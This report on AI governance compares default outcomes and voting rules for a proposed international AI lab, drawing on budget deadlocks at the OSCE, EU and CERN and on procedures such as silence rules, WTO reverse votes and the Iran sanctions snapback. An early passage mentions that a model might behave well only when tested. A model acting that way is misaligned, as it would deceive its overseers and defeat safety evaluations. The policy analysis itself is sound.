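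Before training resumes, the technical team must give the Board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead would not pose intolerable risks. Teams must also present one at fixed checkpoints, such as before a large run begins and before staff start using the finished model internally. Only a supermajority of the Board can let them past a checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also requiring a supermajority to resume after a pause, because that decision may be irreversible.

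Work therefore stops at a checkpoint unless enough Board members accept the safety case. If the Board has five members and needs four votes, for example, the project waits when only three accept it. This would probably happen often. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed because safety tests are unreliable, a model might behave well only when tested, and fear of foreign rivals would tempt the project to accept weak evidence.

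The rule for emergency pauses doesn't say what happens if the Board deadlocks. The Board has the final say on whether to resume training or extend the pause. In the example, three votes are not enough to resume training, but the two sceptics may not have enough votes to extend the pause either. The pause would then lapse if extending it requires approval, or continue if restarting training requires a safety case. The second reading fits the rest of the proposal better, but a real agreement should state it explicitly.

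Governments could copy this rule in a joint lab, though it might work differently there. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Board members chosen for their technical knowledge and limited as far as possible to questions of technical safety, but members appointed by rival governments might vote as those governments instructed. A government that was behind in AI could then demand a better safety case to slow the others down.

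### Drafts in which the restrictions run out

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a cap on training should be lifted. In the example, China and the NATO countries accept a cap for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. In one variant, a subset of the signatories is enough.

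This fallback gives members a simpler question to settle, but they would presumably still disagree, with those who thought AI too dangerous voting to extend and the others to terminate. If they could not decide, the fixed term implies that the cap would end. Finke accepts some risk of this because governments without a way out are more likely to break the agreement. Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice, compared with the twelve months MIRI proposes. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and members would need to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

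Forethought's separate proposal for a global convention also uses a time limit to determine what happens if governments disagree. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when an expert panel decides that AI has begun to speed up technological progress dramatically. Governments would use the month to draft treaties. They could extend the talks, but the promise covers only one month, so development could resume if they agreed on nothing. The pause is deliberately short so that a country more than a month ahead could accept it without losing its lead. The short pause also means that an American government that disliked the drafts could wait for it to end.

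Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that governments buy shares in one or more AI companies and vote as shareholders, instead of forming a council of states. The host government could halt development by law. If the foreign shareholders disagreed, the company would normally keep operating under its managers. Bostrom prefers to rely on company law and property rights because they are well established, while a new scheme for AGI might fail.

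### The defaults compared

"Implied" marks an outcome that follows from the other rules, and "not stated" marks a gap.

| Draft | Decision | Rule | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors both approve | No run |
| Scher and colleagues | Keeping an emergency limit after 30 days | Council consensus | Looser limit returns |
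| Scher and colleagues | Finding a council member in breach | Council consensus; no recusal rule | No finding (implied); the accuser may act alone |
| Scher and colleagues | Budget; Director-General | Council consensus | Not stated |
| Forethought, lab | Starting a training run; budget | Simple majority | The United States decides (implied) |
| Forethought, lab | Deployment; release of weights | Two thirds of votes; in the main text, also six of nine founders | Model stays in the lab (implied) |
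| Forethought, lab | Scaling policy | Two thirds of votes | Not stated |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Passing a checkpoint | Safety case and Board supermajority | Work stops there |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Ending or extending a pause | Board decides; supermajority suggested for resuming | Not stated if it can do neither |
| Finke | Conditions for relaxing the cap | Agreement of all signatories, or of a subset | Two-year extension or termination |
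| Forethought, convention | Treaties drafted during the pause | Not stated | Development resumes after a month (implied) |
| Bostrom | Company plans that some governments oppose | Shareholder votes and host-country law | Company carries on unless the host stops it (implied) |

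## What happens when members cannot agree on a budget?

A joint AI lab can put off releasing a model for a year, but it can't go that long without a budget because it has to pay its guards every month. A founding agreement can deal with a missing budget in three main ways. The authority to spend can lapse, as it does for part of the US government. Spending can continue at last year's level, as in the EU. Or the director's proposed budget can take effect unless the members agree on another.

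Gary Cox, a political scientist at Stanford, traces the practice of letting budgets lapse to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. Parliament let the Crown's spending authority expire every year, so the Crown had to bargain for its renewal. Legislatures in other countries later used the same threat to force policies on their governments, including in Chile before and after its civil war of 1891. Cox regards a shutdown as a bargaining failure, much like a war, because the two sides could have reached the same deal without the harm it caused.

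In Cox's view, only two reforms reliably prevent such failures. One is to make the executive's proposal the default, which many countries did during the twentieth century. This ends the budget battles, but Cox warns that it can also end any hope of limited government. The other is a parliamentary system, where a government that can't pass its budget falls.

A joint lab could borrow the parliamentary rule by making the director resign if no budget passes, but the dispute would be between governments, and a new director would face the same dispute. Making the director's draft the default would more reliably produce a budget, but whoever chose the director would then largely determine what was in it. In the earlier bargaining example, A wanted 10 units of training and B wanted 4. If the director drafted a budget for 10, A would veto every alternative and the lab would do 10 units of training.

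### The EU's provisional twelfths

The European Parliament and the Council have to agree on the EU's budget each year. If they have not done so by 1 January, Article 315 of the EU treaty applies, in the part headed *Institutional and Financial Provisions*. For each chapter of the budget, the EU may spend up to one twelfth of last year's amount every month, but no more than one twelfth of the amount in the new draft. If *L* is last year's figure and *D* is the draft's, the monthly limit is

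min(*L*, *D*) / 12.

Suppose a chapter had €120 million last year. If the draft raises it to €180 million, the limit is €10 million a month. If the draft cuts it to €96 million, the limit is €8 million a month. A new chapter had nothing last year, so it gets nothing. A proposed cut therefore takes effect at once, and the Commission, which writes the draft, can lower the default but not raise it.

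Twelfths also cause trouble when spending is uneven across the year. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament, the EU's predecessor used them in 1980, 1985, 1987 and 1988, and each time the Commission obtained a quarter of the year's farm commitments in January because farm payments bunched early. The 1985 case followed the European Parliament's rejection of the draft budget by 390 votes to 5 (Hansard, 1985). Article 315 now lets the Council authorise extra spending on a proposal from the Commission. The decision takes effect after thirty days unless a majority of all members of the European Parliament votes to reduce the amount.

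An AI lab would need a similar exception. A four-month training run costing $600 million would require $150 million a month. Even if the lab had spent $600 million the year before, the twelfths rule would allow it only $50 million a month, and the run would stop.

The EU also sets spending ceilings for several years at a time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation laying down the multiannual financial framework* (2025) explains that these require unanimity among the governments and the Parliament's consent. If the governments have not adopted new ceilings, those for the last year stay in force under Article 312(4) (reproduced on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). The present ceilings run to the end of 2027, so without a new agreement the 2027 ceilings would also apply in 2028. Ceilings only limit spending, so the EU would still need an annual budget or twelfths to spend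 anything.

In late 2020, Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's next set of spending ceilings and the pandemic recovery plan because of a new rule tying funds to the rule of law. Without a deal, the EU could have kept spending the 2020 amounts in monthly twelfths, but it could not have paid for new programmes or the recovery plan, Agence Europe reported. The two governments gave way in December, after the other leaders accepted a declaration on how the Commission would apply the rule. Both countries stood to receive large sums from the blocked package, which probably made the default hard for them to accept.

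### CERN's rule for unfinished projects

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, resembles a joint AI lab more closely because it builds expensive machines over many years. Under the version of its financial rules that CERN (2017) put to its Council, if there is no budget, the director-general may spend a quarter of last year's operating expenses each quarter. Approved multi-year projects can keep drawing money up to their agreed cost to completion, while other projects need the Council's specific approval. The director-general may also spend whatever is needed to preserve CERN's assets and meet its legal obligations. CERN revised its financial rules again in June 2024, according to its *Resources planning and controlling* (2024).

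Under a rule that lets a training run finish if its total cost has been approved, only new runs would have to wait for a vote. Two governments might still disagree about whether they had approved a particular run, but they could check for a recorded cost to completion. The rule would also give the more ambitious government a reason to get one very large project approved early, before anyone knew what it would produce.

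If CERN has no budget, its members must pay half of last year's total by 10 February and another 30 per cent by 10 June. They owe the balance only once they adopt a budget. In a deadlock lasting all year, CERN would therefore collect 80 per cent of the previous budget, although it would have authority to run its operations at the full rate. It can cover a shortfall with short-term bank loans.

The convention of EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, provides for provisional twelfths when members have not agreed on a budget, and requires them to pay the necessary amounts every month. The rule appears in *Article 10 The Budget*, part of a collection of space law published by Japan's space agency, JAXA. *Annex II* in the same collection contains the financial provisions of the European Space Agency's convention. These require the Council to approve budgets before the year begins,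 but they set no default if it doesn't and leave the details to separate regulations.

### The OSCE's five-year budget deadlock

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which monitors elections and runs field missions, has had to fall back on the previous year's budget for longer than anyone intended. Its 57 members, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopt its budget by consensus. Under the OSCE's *Financial Regulations* (1996), if there is no budget on 1 January, officials may spend 25 per cent of the previous one by 31 March and then one twelfth a month, with no time limit, "until the new Budget is adopted".

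OSCE members adopted a 2021 budget of €138,204,100 in August of that year, according to the organisation's *Funding and budget*. They did not adopt another until 19 March 2026. In between, the OSCE ran on about €11.5 million a month.

Several governments blocked a new OSCE budget for different reasons. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reported that Russia objected mainly to the work of the OSCE's human rights office, which also monitors elections, while Armenia and Azerbaijan used their vetoes over the OSCE's role in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict (*OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*, 2026). Her December 2022 article *Will Russia Kill the OSCE?* described Russia as using the budget to try to shut down that office and the OSCE's media freedom representative. Azerbaijan refused to consider a draft budget after the OSCE sent a team to the Armenian side of the border,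 according to Caucasus Watch's *Azerbaijan Will Not Consider OSCE Draft Budget*.

The problems began in the first year, 2022. Friesendorf and Kartsonaki, researchers at the University of Hamburg, wrote that monthly allotments made strategic planning impossible and that high inflation left the OSCE short of money for some activities. Austrian consumer prices rose by 8.6 per cent in 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2023, so an unchanged budget lost almost 15 per cent of its value over the two years.

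The OSCE's secretary general, Sinirlioğlu (2025), reported in *Unified budget proposal Presentation to the Permanent Council* that accumulated inflation in Austria had reached 27.4 per cent by October 2025. Dividing each budget by 1.274 gives its value in 2021 prices.

| Budget | Millions of euros | In 2021 prices | Change in real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 budget | 138.2 | 138.2 | – |
| Same amount, October 2025 | 138.2 | 108.5 | −21.5% |
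| Secretary general's 2026 proposal | 161.1 | 126.5 | −8.5% |
| 2026 budget as adopted | 123.1 | 96.6 | −30.1% |

Sinirlioğlu's proposed increase of 16.6 per cent would thus still have been a cut in real terms. The figures are approximate, because about four fifths of the OSCE's staff worked in field operations, where prices rose at different rates, and they leave out inflation after October 2025. But without any vote, inflation probably reduced the budget's real value by about twice as much as the members later cut by agreement.

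By then, some parts of the organisation had 20 to 30 per cent of their posts vacant. The Secretariat faced a deficit of €2.1 million, and Sinirlioğlu warned that from November it would not be able to pay for energy, basic IT or interpreters for its meetings. On 30 October the members still disagreed on the budget, but they agreed to let the Secretariat use €2,028,500 left over from 2024 as an emergency payment. In statements attached to the OSCE's *2025 Additional and Revised Provisional Expenditure Authorization for the Secretariat* (2025), Canada called the piecemeal approach bad financial management, and the EU states wanted surpluses returned to members in future.

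Two things had changed by the time the members reached a deal. Armenia and Azerbaijan signed a peace agreement in August 2025, and the OSCE closed the bodies it had set up to mediate between them, which removed the two countries' objection. According to *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance* (Liechtenstein, 2025), the United States demanded in December that the annual budget be cut by at least €15 million by the end of 2026 and threatened to leave. The members cut €15.1 million three months later.

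The United States could not have achieved that cut with a veto alone, because blocking the budget would only have kept spending at €138.2 million. Its threat to leave made failing to agree worse for the governments that wanted it to stay. It's less clear why Russia stopped objecting. The human rights office survived because the default budget had also funded it, although that money bought less each year.

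*OSCE 2026 Unified Budget approved* (Italian Delegation to the OSCE, 2026) puts the cuts at 9.1 per cent for most of the Secretariat, 8.1 per cent for the autonomous institutions, including the human rights office, and 8 to 8.9 per cent for the field missions. The overall cut was 10.9 per cent, so there must have been deeper cuts elsewhere, perhaps partly from closing the mediation bodies. The OSCE (2026) announced that more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff would have to leave.

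### Spending that runs out

In December 2005, the UN General Assembly approved a two-year budget of about $3.8 billion but let the secretary-general spend only $950 million at first, enough for six months. The United States and other large contributors wanted management reforms before releasing the rest. Many developing countries resented the condition and voted down parts of the reform plan in the spring. In June 2006, with the money about to run out, the Assembly lifted the cap without a vote. The United States, Japan and Australia dissociated themselves from the decision but did not block it.

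The contributors had obtained some reforms, but fewer than they wanted, and when the deadline came they were unwilling to let the UN run out of money. The cap, like the threat to delete a checkpoint, could work only if they were willing to enforce it.

American politicians have repeatedly let government funding lapse. When Congress and the president fail to agree on funding, the agencies that depend on annual spending laws have to stop much of their work. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, the longest until then, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $11 billion in lost output, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress Could End Government Shutdown Drama Once and For All*. Some work continues during a shutdown, because almost three quarters of federal programmes get their money outside the annual process and some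 staff, such as air traffic controllers, have had to work without pay.

The OSCE went without a budget for 1,538 days, about 36 times as long as the American shutdown. The OSCE's milder default probably explains part of the difference, but it also needed the consent of 57 governments, two of which were at war with each other. The American shutdown did not settle the budget dispute, and when it ended, much of the government returned to stopgap funding that was due to expire on 30 January 2026.

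### The dispute over automatic stopgaps

Congress usually avoids a shutdown by passing a stopgap law called a continuing resolution. Some members want stopgap funding to be automatic. Under the Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, funding would continue at current levels for two weeks at a time until Congress passed a budget. To discourage delay, the bill would stop members from travelling at public expense and from considering most other business.

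The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget supports automatic stopgap funding, arguing that it would let legislators bargain over the whole budget without a crisis every few months. In response to concerns about endless delay, it cites evidence that American states with automatic stopgaps pass budgets on time as often as states without them.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *An Automatic Continuing Resolution Is Not a Good Solution for Government Shutdowns* opposes the 2026 version of the bill. Ordinary stopgap laws expire and include adjustments for programmes whose costs have risen, such as rental assistance, but an automatic one would do neither. Anyone who wanted a smaller government could block every new budget while inflation reduced the real value of existing funding. A president could veto spending increases indefinitely without causing a shutdown, and the bill's wording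 might also let them withhold money from programmes they oppose. The limits on travel and other business would put pressure on Congress but hardly any on the president.

The OSCE's experience supports the Center's fear of a long freeze, while the state evidence suggests that one isn't inevitable. But the states may be a poor guide to international organisations. A governor and legislature face the same voters, who can punish them for failing to pass a budget, whereas Azerbaijan's government faced few domestic consequences for blocking the OSCE's. A joint AI lab would be closer to the OSCE in this respect. Cox points out that changing the default also changes everyone's bargaining power, so whoever would lose from such a reform has a reason to object. Founders of a new lab could choose the default before they know which side of a budget dispute they will be on.

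### Flat funding in an AI lab

If the cost of a leading training run keeps rising, a lab whose budget is held at last year's level will gradually fall behind the leading labs. Suppose a lab has $1 billion a year and spends $300 million on salaries, security and other running costs, and the remaining $700 million on one leading run. For illustration, assume its budget stays flat while running costs rise by 5 per cent a year and the cost of a leading run doubles every year.

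| Years at the same budget | Left for training ($ million) | Cost of a leading run ($ million) | Share the lab can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 700 | 100% |
| 1 | 685 | 1,400 | 49% |
| 2 | 669 | 2,800 | 24% |
| 3 | 653 | 5,600 | 12% |

After three years of deadlock, the lab could afford about an eighth of a leading training run. A government with strong AI companies at home might not mind this and could keep blocking the budget, while a partner that relied on the joint lab would feel pressure to accept that government's terms.

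This would slowly freeze the lab's position, though its models could still improve. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, $653 million in the third year would buy the equivalent of a run about 25 times as large as the first, even if chips got no cheaper. Flat funding would therefore not stop dangerous progress, and a cautious government that wanted to stop it would need a limit on the training itself.

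Linking the default budget to prices would avoid some of the damage. Sinirlioğlu backed automatic indexing for the OSCE, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities acknowledges that adjusting for inflation would reduce the harm of a freeze, though spending priorities would still not change. For an AI lab, a general price index would protect salaries but not the training budget. An index based on the cost of leading training runs would double the training budget every year in this example without anyone voting for it. A cautious government would probably refuse to sign an agreement with that provision.

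The project would have to pay for salaries and security under any default, including one that stops training. The OSCE came close to losing its IT services because it was short about €2 million, and in an AI lab the people who run the computers also help keep the weights from being stolen. Unpaid engineers could quickly find work at a rival. An exception like CERN's, for preserving assets and meeting legal obligations, would cover much of this spending, but a member that wants training to continue might argue that idle chips lose value and so should be used for training. The founding agreement would have to list the protected costs, such as wages, guards, cybersecurity and the monitoring of models already in use, and explicitly exclude new training.

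## Can a voting procedure get past one objector?

The OSCE went more than four years without a new budget because any of its 57 members could refuse one. Organisations that work by consensus have invented several procedures to stop a single government from blocking a decision. These range in strength from one that only makes objecting more awkward to one that puts a measure into effect unless every member votes against it.

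### Plain consensus: the autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon can find and attack a target with little or no human control. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. An expert group's mandate to work out the elements of an agreement ended in November 2026, when the group was due to report to a Review Conference.

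About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations.

Russia's first objections were procedural. The day before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers such as the EU taking the floor. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and its objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The argument over the text came at the end of the week, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The majority first asked for talks on a binding protocol, then settled during Friday night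 for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at two in the morning, but Russia had got both removed by half past three.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was disappointing but could have been much worse. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but its complaint that Russia and the United States can each veto the next stage too is clearly correct, because that stage also requires consensus.

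The majority made the concessions, probably because of the default outcome. Without a decision, the talks had no mandate to continue, which Russia could accept but the majority could not.

Supporters of a blocked treaty can take it to another forum. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that required consensus. Five days later, the UN General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Changing forums gets past an objector but doesn't bind it, since a government need not sign a treaty it dislikes. In a joint AI lab, this would help only if the other members could do without the objector's money and chips.

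### Silence procedures

Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text and sets a deadline, often a few days away. The text is adopted unless a member objects in writing by then. An objection "breaks the silence", and the chair has to reopen the talks or drop the proposal.

In an ordinary consensus meeting, a reluctant government can ask for more time or wait for someone else to object. Under a silence procedure, doing nothing counts as consent, so a government that wants to stop the text must send a signed letter by a fixed time. This often eliminates weak objections, but a government that cares about the question can easily write the letter and still block the text.

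In February 2003, as an American invasion of Iraq approached, NATO's secretary general sought approval to begin planning the defence of Turkey. He used the silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects. France and Belgium objected in writing, with German support. Six days later the allies approved the planning in another NATO committee, where France had no seat because it had left the military command in the 1960s. Belgium and Germany had by then dropped their opposition, so the change of committee only had to get around France.

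The OSCE lets its chair pass decisions between meetings if no member objects by a deadline. In July 2017 its members appointed all four top officials this way, after their ministers had agreed on the names in person. Three years later, Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Turkey objected to renewing two of the four. Other governments then withheld consent for the other two, and all four posts were vacant until December.

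The UN General Assembly normally decides by majority vote, or by two thirds on important questions. When the pandemic stopped it from meeting in March 2020, its members agreed to a silence procedure, under which the president could circulate a draft for at least 72 hours and it would pass if no member objected. A resolution on global solidarity passed this way on 2 April. A rival Russian draft, which criticised sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval, failed because several governments objected. In June a few governments, including Britain, India and the United States, held up a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary over a phrase that resembled a Chinese slogan.

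For those months, the silence procedure gave each of 193 governments a veto that they don't usually have. Once the UN General Assembly could vote again, in September, it passed a broad resolution on the pandemic by 169 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Under the silence procedure, either country could have blocked it by objecting. A lab that normally decides by majority should therefore treat an objection under a silence procedure as a request for a vote.

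### Consensus minus one

A member accused of breaking the rules is unlikely to consent to its own punishment. In Prague in January 1992, the members of the OSCE's predecessor agreed they could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments. Every other member still had to agree, and the action had to be political and take effect outside that state's territory.

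In July 1992, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe used a rule that let it act without the consent of the offending state to suspend Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. Russia had resisted suspension in the spring but went along with it. Yugoslavia stayed out until November 2000. The rule got past Yugoslavia's objection, but the war continued until 1995, so suspension did little to change Yugoslavia's conduct.

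The OSCE has not suspended any country since. The rule removes only the target's veto, so a single ally can still block a suspension. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, would certainly have objected to suspending Russia.

The chance of finding such an ally grows with the number of members. Suppose each member other than the target would protect it with probability *p*, independently of the rest. In an organisation of *n* members, the others all agree to act with probability

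(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *p* is 10 per cent, this gives 0.3 per cent for an organisation of 57 members, 39 per cent for ten, 66 per cent for five and 81 per cent for three. Consensus minus one therefore suits a small lab much better than it suits the OSCE, although with only two members it lets one side decide alone. But governments' alliances aren't random. In a lab of five that included two close allies, the others might never be able to suspend either of them, whatever it did.

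OSCE members have had more success with a procedure for gathering evidence. Under the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, ten members can send experts to investigate another member without its consent, and 45 governments used it over Ukraine in March 2022. Members of a joint AI lab could let any two governments order an inspection, and require the harder vote only to decide what to do about the findings.

### Reverse votes at the World Trade Organization

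Before 1995, a panel of trade experts could rule that a country had broken the world trade rules, but the ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. The European Community blocked two rulings against its banana import rules, in 1993 and 1994.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, reversed the voting rule. Its members must adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one of the parties appeals or all the members present agree to reject it. Rejection would require the winning party's agreement, so adoption is practically automatic. The Europeans lost another banana case in 1997 and could not block the ruling, but they did not settle the dispute until 2009, after the United States had retaliated with tariffs. A reverse vote can therefore get a ruling adopted without getting the loser to comply.

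Appeals went to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. The WTO's members appointed them by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the terms of two of the three remaining judges ended, so the body could no longer hear new appeals.

This also disabled the reverse vote. Members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending when the appeals body has no judges to decide it. In November 2022, Indonesia lost a case about its ban on nickel exports. It appealed within days, which kept the ruling from taking effect.

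American administrations of both parties argued that the judges had exceeded their powers, created obligations that no government had accepted and missed their deadlines. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism. The United States could no longer block a ruling it thought wrong, so its veto over appointments was its strongest remaining leverage. The founders could have avoided the breakdown by letting judges serve until they were replaced, but that would not have addressed the American complaints.

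The EU has a reverse vote with a lower threshold. Since 2011, a fine that the European Commission recommends for a eurozone country with an excessive deficit takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. In 2016 Spain and Portugal became liable for such fines, and the Commission recommended fines of zero. The reverse vote had made it harder for governments to block a penalty, but the Commission still had to be willing to propose one.

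### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The Western drafters worried that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions, so they wrote a reverse vote into the resolution.

Any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions would return. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain or France could bring the sanctions back on its own and nobody could stop it. The United Nations' *7488th Meeting (AM)* records that the provisions of the resolution that created this procedure would expire after ten years, and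 the Council would then drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

| Date | Event | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | France, Germany and the UK notify the Council | – | The 30 days begin |
| 19 September 2025 | Vote to continue sanctions relief | 4–9–2 | Fails |
| 26 September 2025 | Vote to extend the resolution by six months | 4–9–2 | Fails |
| 27 September 2025 | The 30 days end | – | Sanctions return, on the Western reading |
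| 18 October 2025 | The ten years end | – | The resolution lapses, on the Russian and Chinese reading |
| March, June and July 2026 | Votes to put Iran on the agenda | 11–2–2 | Pass |
| 17 September 2026 | Vote to extend the expert panel | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |

A Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran needed nine votes and got four, so the Western powers did not have to use their vetoes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension to allow more diplomacy. France replied that Iran had refused even minimal steps, such as accounting for 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. That proposal also failed, and the Russian delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails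 to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

Russia and China argue that the three European governments had no standing to trigger the mechanism, partly because they had broken the deal themselves. If that is right, the ten years ran uninterrupted and the whole resolution lapsed in October. If the European notification was valid, the sanctions came back three weeks earlier and are still in force. The drafters wrote both defaults into the resolution but gave nobody the power to rule on which applied.

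Governments that accepted the snapback acted on it, and the EU restored its own sanctions within two days. Inside the UN, the result has depended on the kind of vote. Decisions about the agenda are procedural, so they need only nine votes and cannot be vetoed, and eleven members could keep Iran on the agenda (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2026). Members of the panel of experts that should watch for violations need consensus to take up their posts, and there was none for a year (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The same eleven votes then failed to extend the panel's mandate because Russia and China could veto that decision. The mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

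Overriding a government on one question can also make it use its remaining vetoes more freely. By August 2026 the UN Security Council had gone eight months without agreeing on chairs for any of its committees, including those with no connection to Iran. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) quotes an analyst at the International Crisis Group who sees this as Russian retaliation for the snapback. Russia and China also blocked the Council's programme of work for March, as the Russian delegate acknowledged in a United Nations transcript.

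A default may work only if the members recognise it. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the same mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, although it had left the nuclear deal in 2018. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disputed its right to do so. The United States declared the sanctions restored in September, but hardly any other government applied them, and the next administration withdrew the claim. When other countries used the mechanism in 2025, its wording was the same, but many more governments accepted that they were entitled to use it.

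The two cases support the idea, except that the objector's recognition of the default matters less than recognition by whoever has to carry it out. European banks could freeze Iranian money without Russia's consent, but the UN needed that consent to staff an expert panel. In a joint AI lab, whoever controls the machines would have to carry out the default. If that were the host government, and it denied that a default pause had begun, the training run could continue even if the other members had read the agreement correctly.

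### Choosing a procedure for three to ten members

Consensus and reverse consensus are the two ends of one scale. Suppose a measure takes effect unless at least *m* of a lab's *n* members vote against it. When *m* is 1, any member can block the measure, which is consensus. When *m* equals *n*, the measure fails only if everyone votes against it, including whoever proposed it, which is reverse consensus. Any *n* − *m* + 1 members can pass a measure by not voting against it, so in a lab of seven with *m* set at 5, three members are enough.

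Full reversal, under which a proposal passes unless every member objects, therefore gives a lone supporter as much power as a lone objector had before. If this rule applied to training runs, the most ambitious member could start any run it liked, and if it applied to requests to pause, the most cautious member could stop everything. Reverse votes look safer where an independent body makes the proposal, as at the WTO, or where *m*, the number of objections needed to block it, is well below *n*, the number of members.

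| Decision | Procedure that would suit it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routine matters, such as inspection dates and staff rules | Silence for 72 hours, then a vote if anyone objects | Members object to everything in order to gain leverage elsewhere |
| Suspending a member's access after a breach | Consensus minus one in a lab of three to five; a supermajority without the accused in a larger one | An ally protects the accused |
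| Accepting an independent safety team's finding | Reverse vote: the finding stands unless two thirds reject it | A member blocks appointments to the team |
| Appointing the director or the safety team | Supermajority, with the incumbents staying until replaced | Members who like the incumbents block every successor |
| Publishing model weights | Ordinary consensus | The weights stay private though most members want them out |

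Consensus suits decisions to publish weights because publication can't be undone, whereas a mistaken refusal only causes delay. The rules for the safety team need the most careful drafting. A reverse vote on the team's findings would achieve little if one government could block appointments and leave the team without members, so decisions on appointments, funding and access to the machines have to be as hard to block as the findings.

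### Would governments join a lab that could overrule them?

A government may refuse to join an organisation in which others can outvote it, particularly one that handles a technology with military uses. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relied partly on language models, finds some support for this worry. It finds that unanimity makes it easier to recruit members and tends to improve compliance, but slows decisions. Small organisations and security organisations are the most likely to require unanimity, and a joint AI lab would be both. The United States apparently did not join the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because developing countries would not accept weighted votes.

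Yet governments often join organisations that can overrule them. Of 266 international organisations in the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 20 per cent used weighted voting and 35 per cent required unanimity. The technical unions of the nineteenth century were among the first to adopt majority voting, and they persuaded governments to give up their vetoes by keeping to narrow subjects. A joint lab could do the same by listing the few questions on which a member can be overruled and keeping the veto for the rest.

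Intelsat's early rules offered another compromise, which let the Europeans delay an important decision but not block it. Such a decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 per cent from other members, which required at least some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the Americans could reach without any Europeans. The delay gave the Europeans time to argue and look for a better offer, and they joined Intelsat even without a lasting veto.

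They had little bargaining power, though, because the United States could have built the satellite system alone, according to Forethought. Governments that bring something the project can't replace have insisted on more power to block decisions. ITER, the fusion project whose members include China, the EU, India, Russia and the United States, weights its members' votes but requires unanimity for its budget and the choice of its director-general. A country supplying a third of a joint lab's chips would probably ask for the same, while a smaller partner that mainly wanted access to the models might accept the 60-day rule.

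## How do bodies with two equal sides break a tie?

The procedures that isolate a lone objector need other members to outvote it. In a lab with two equal members, such as the United States and China, neither can outvote the other. Lowering the required majority from unanimity to two-thirds or a simple majority doesn't help. If each side holds half the votes and votes as a block, a motion gets 0, 50 or 100 per cent of the vote, so all three thresholds require both sides to agree.

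The founders of a joint lab with two equal sides can bring in a third party to break ties, settle them by chance, or divide authority in advance so that each side decides some questions alone. They can also leave ties unbroken, as MIRI's drafters did for their two-member council, where a tie keeps the existing rules in force.

### Six commissioners on the Canadian border

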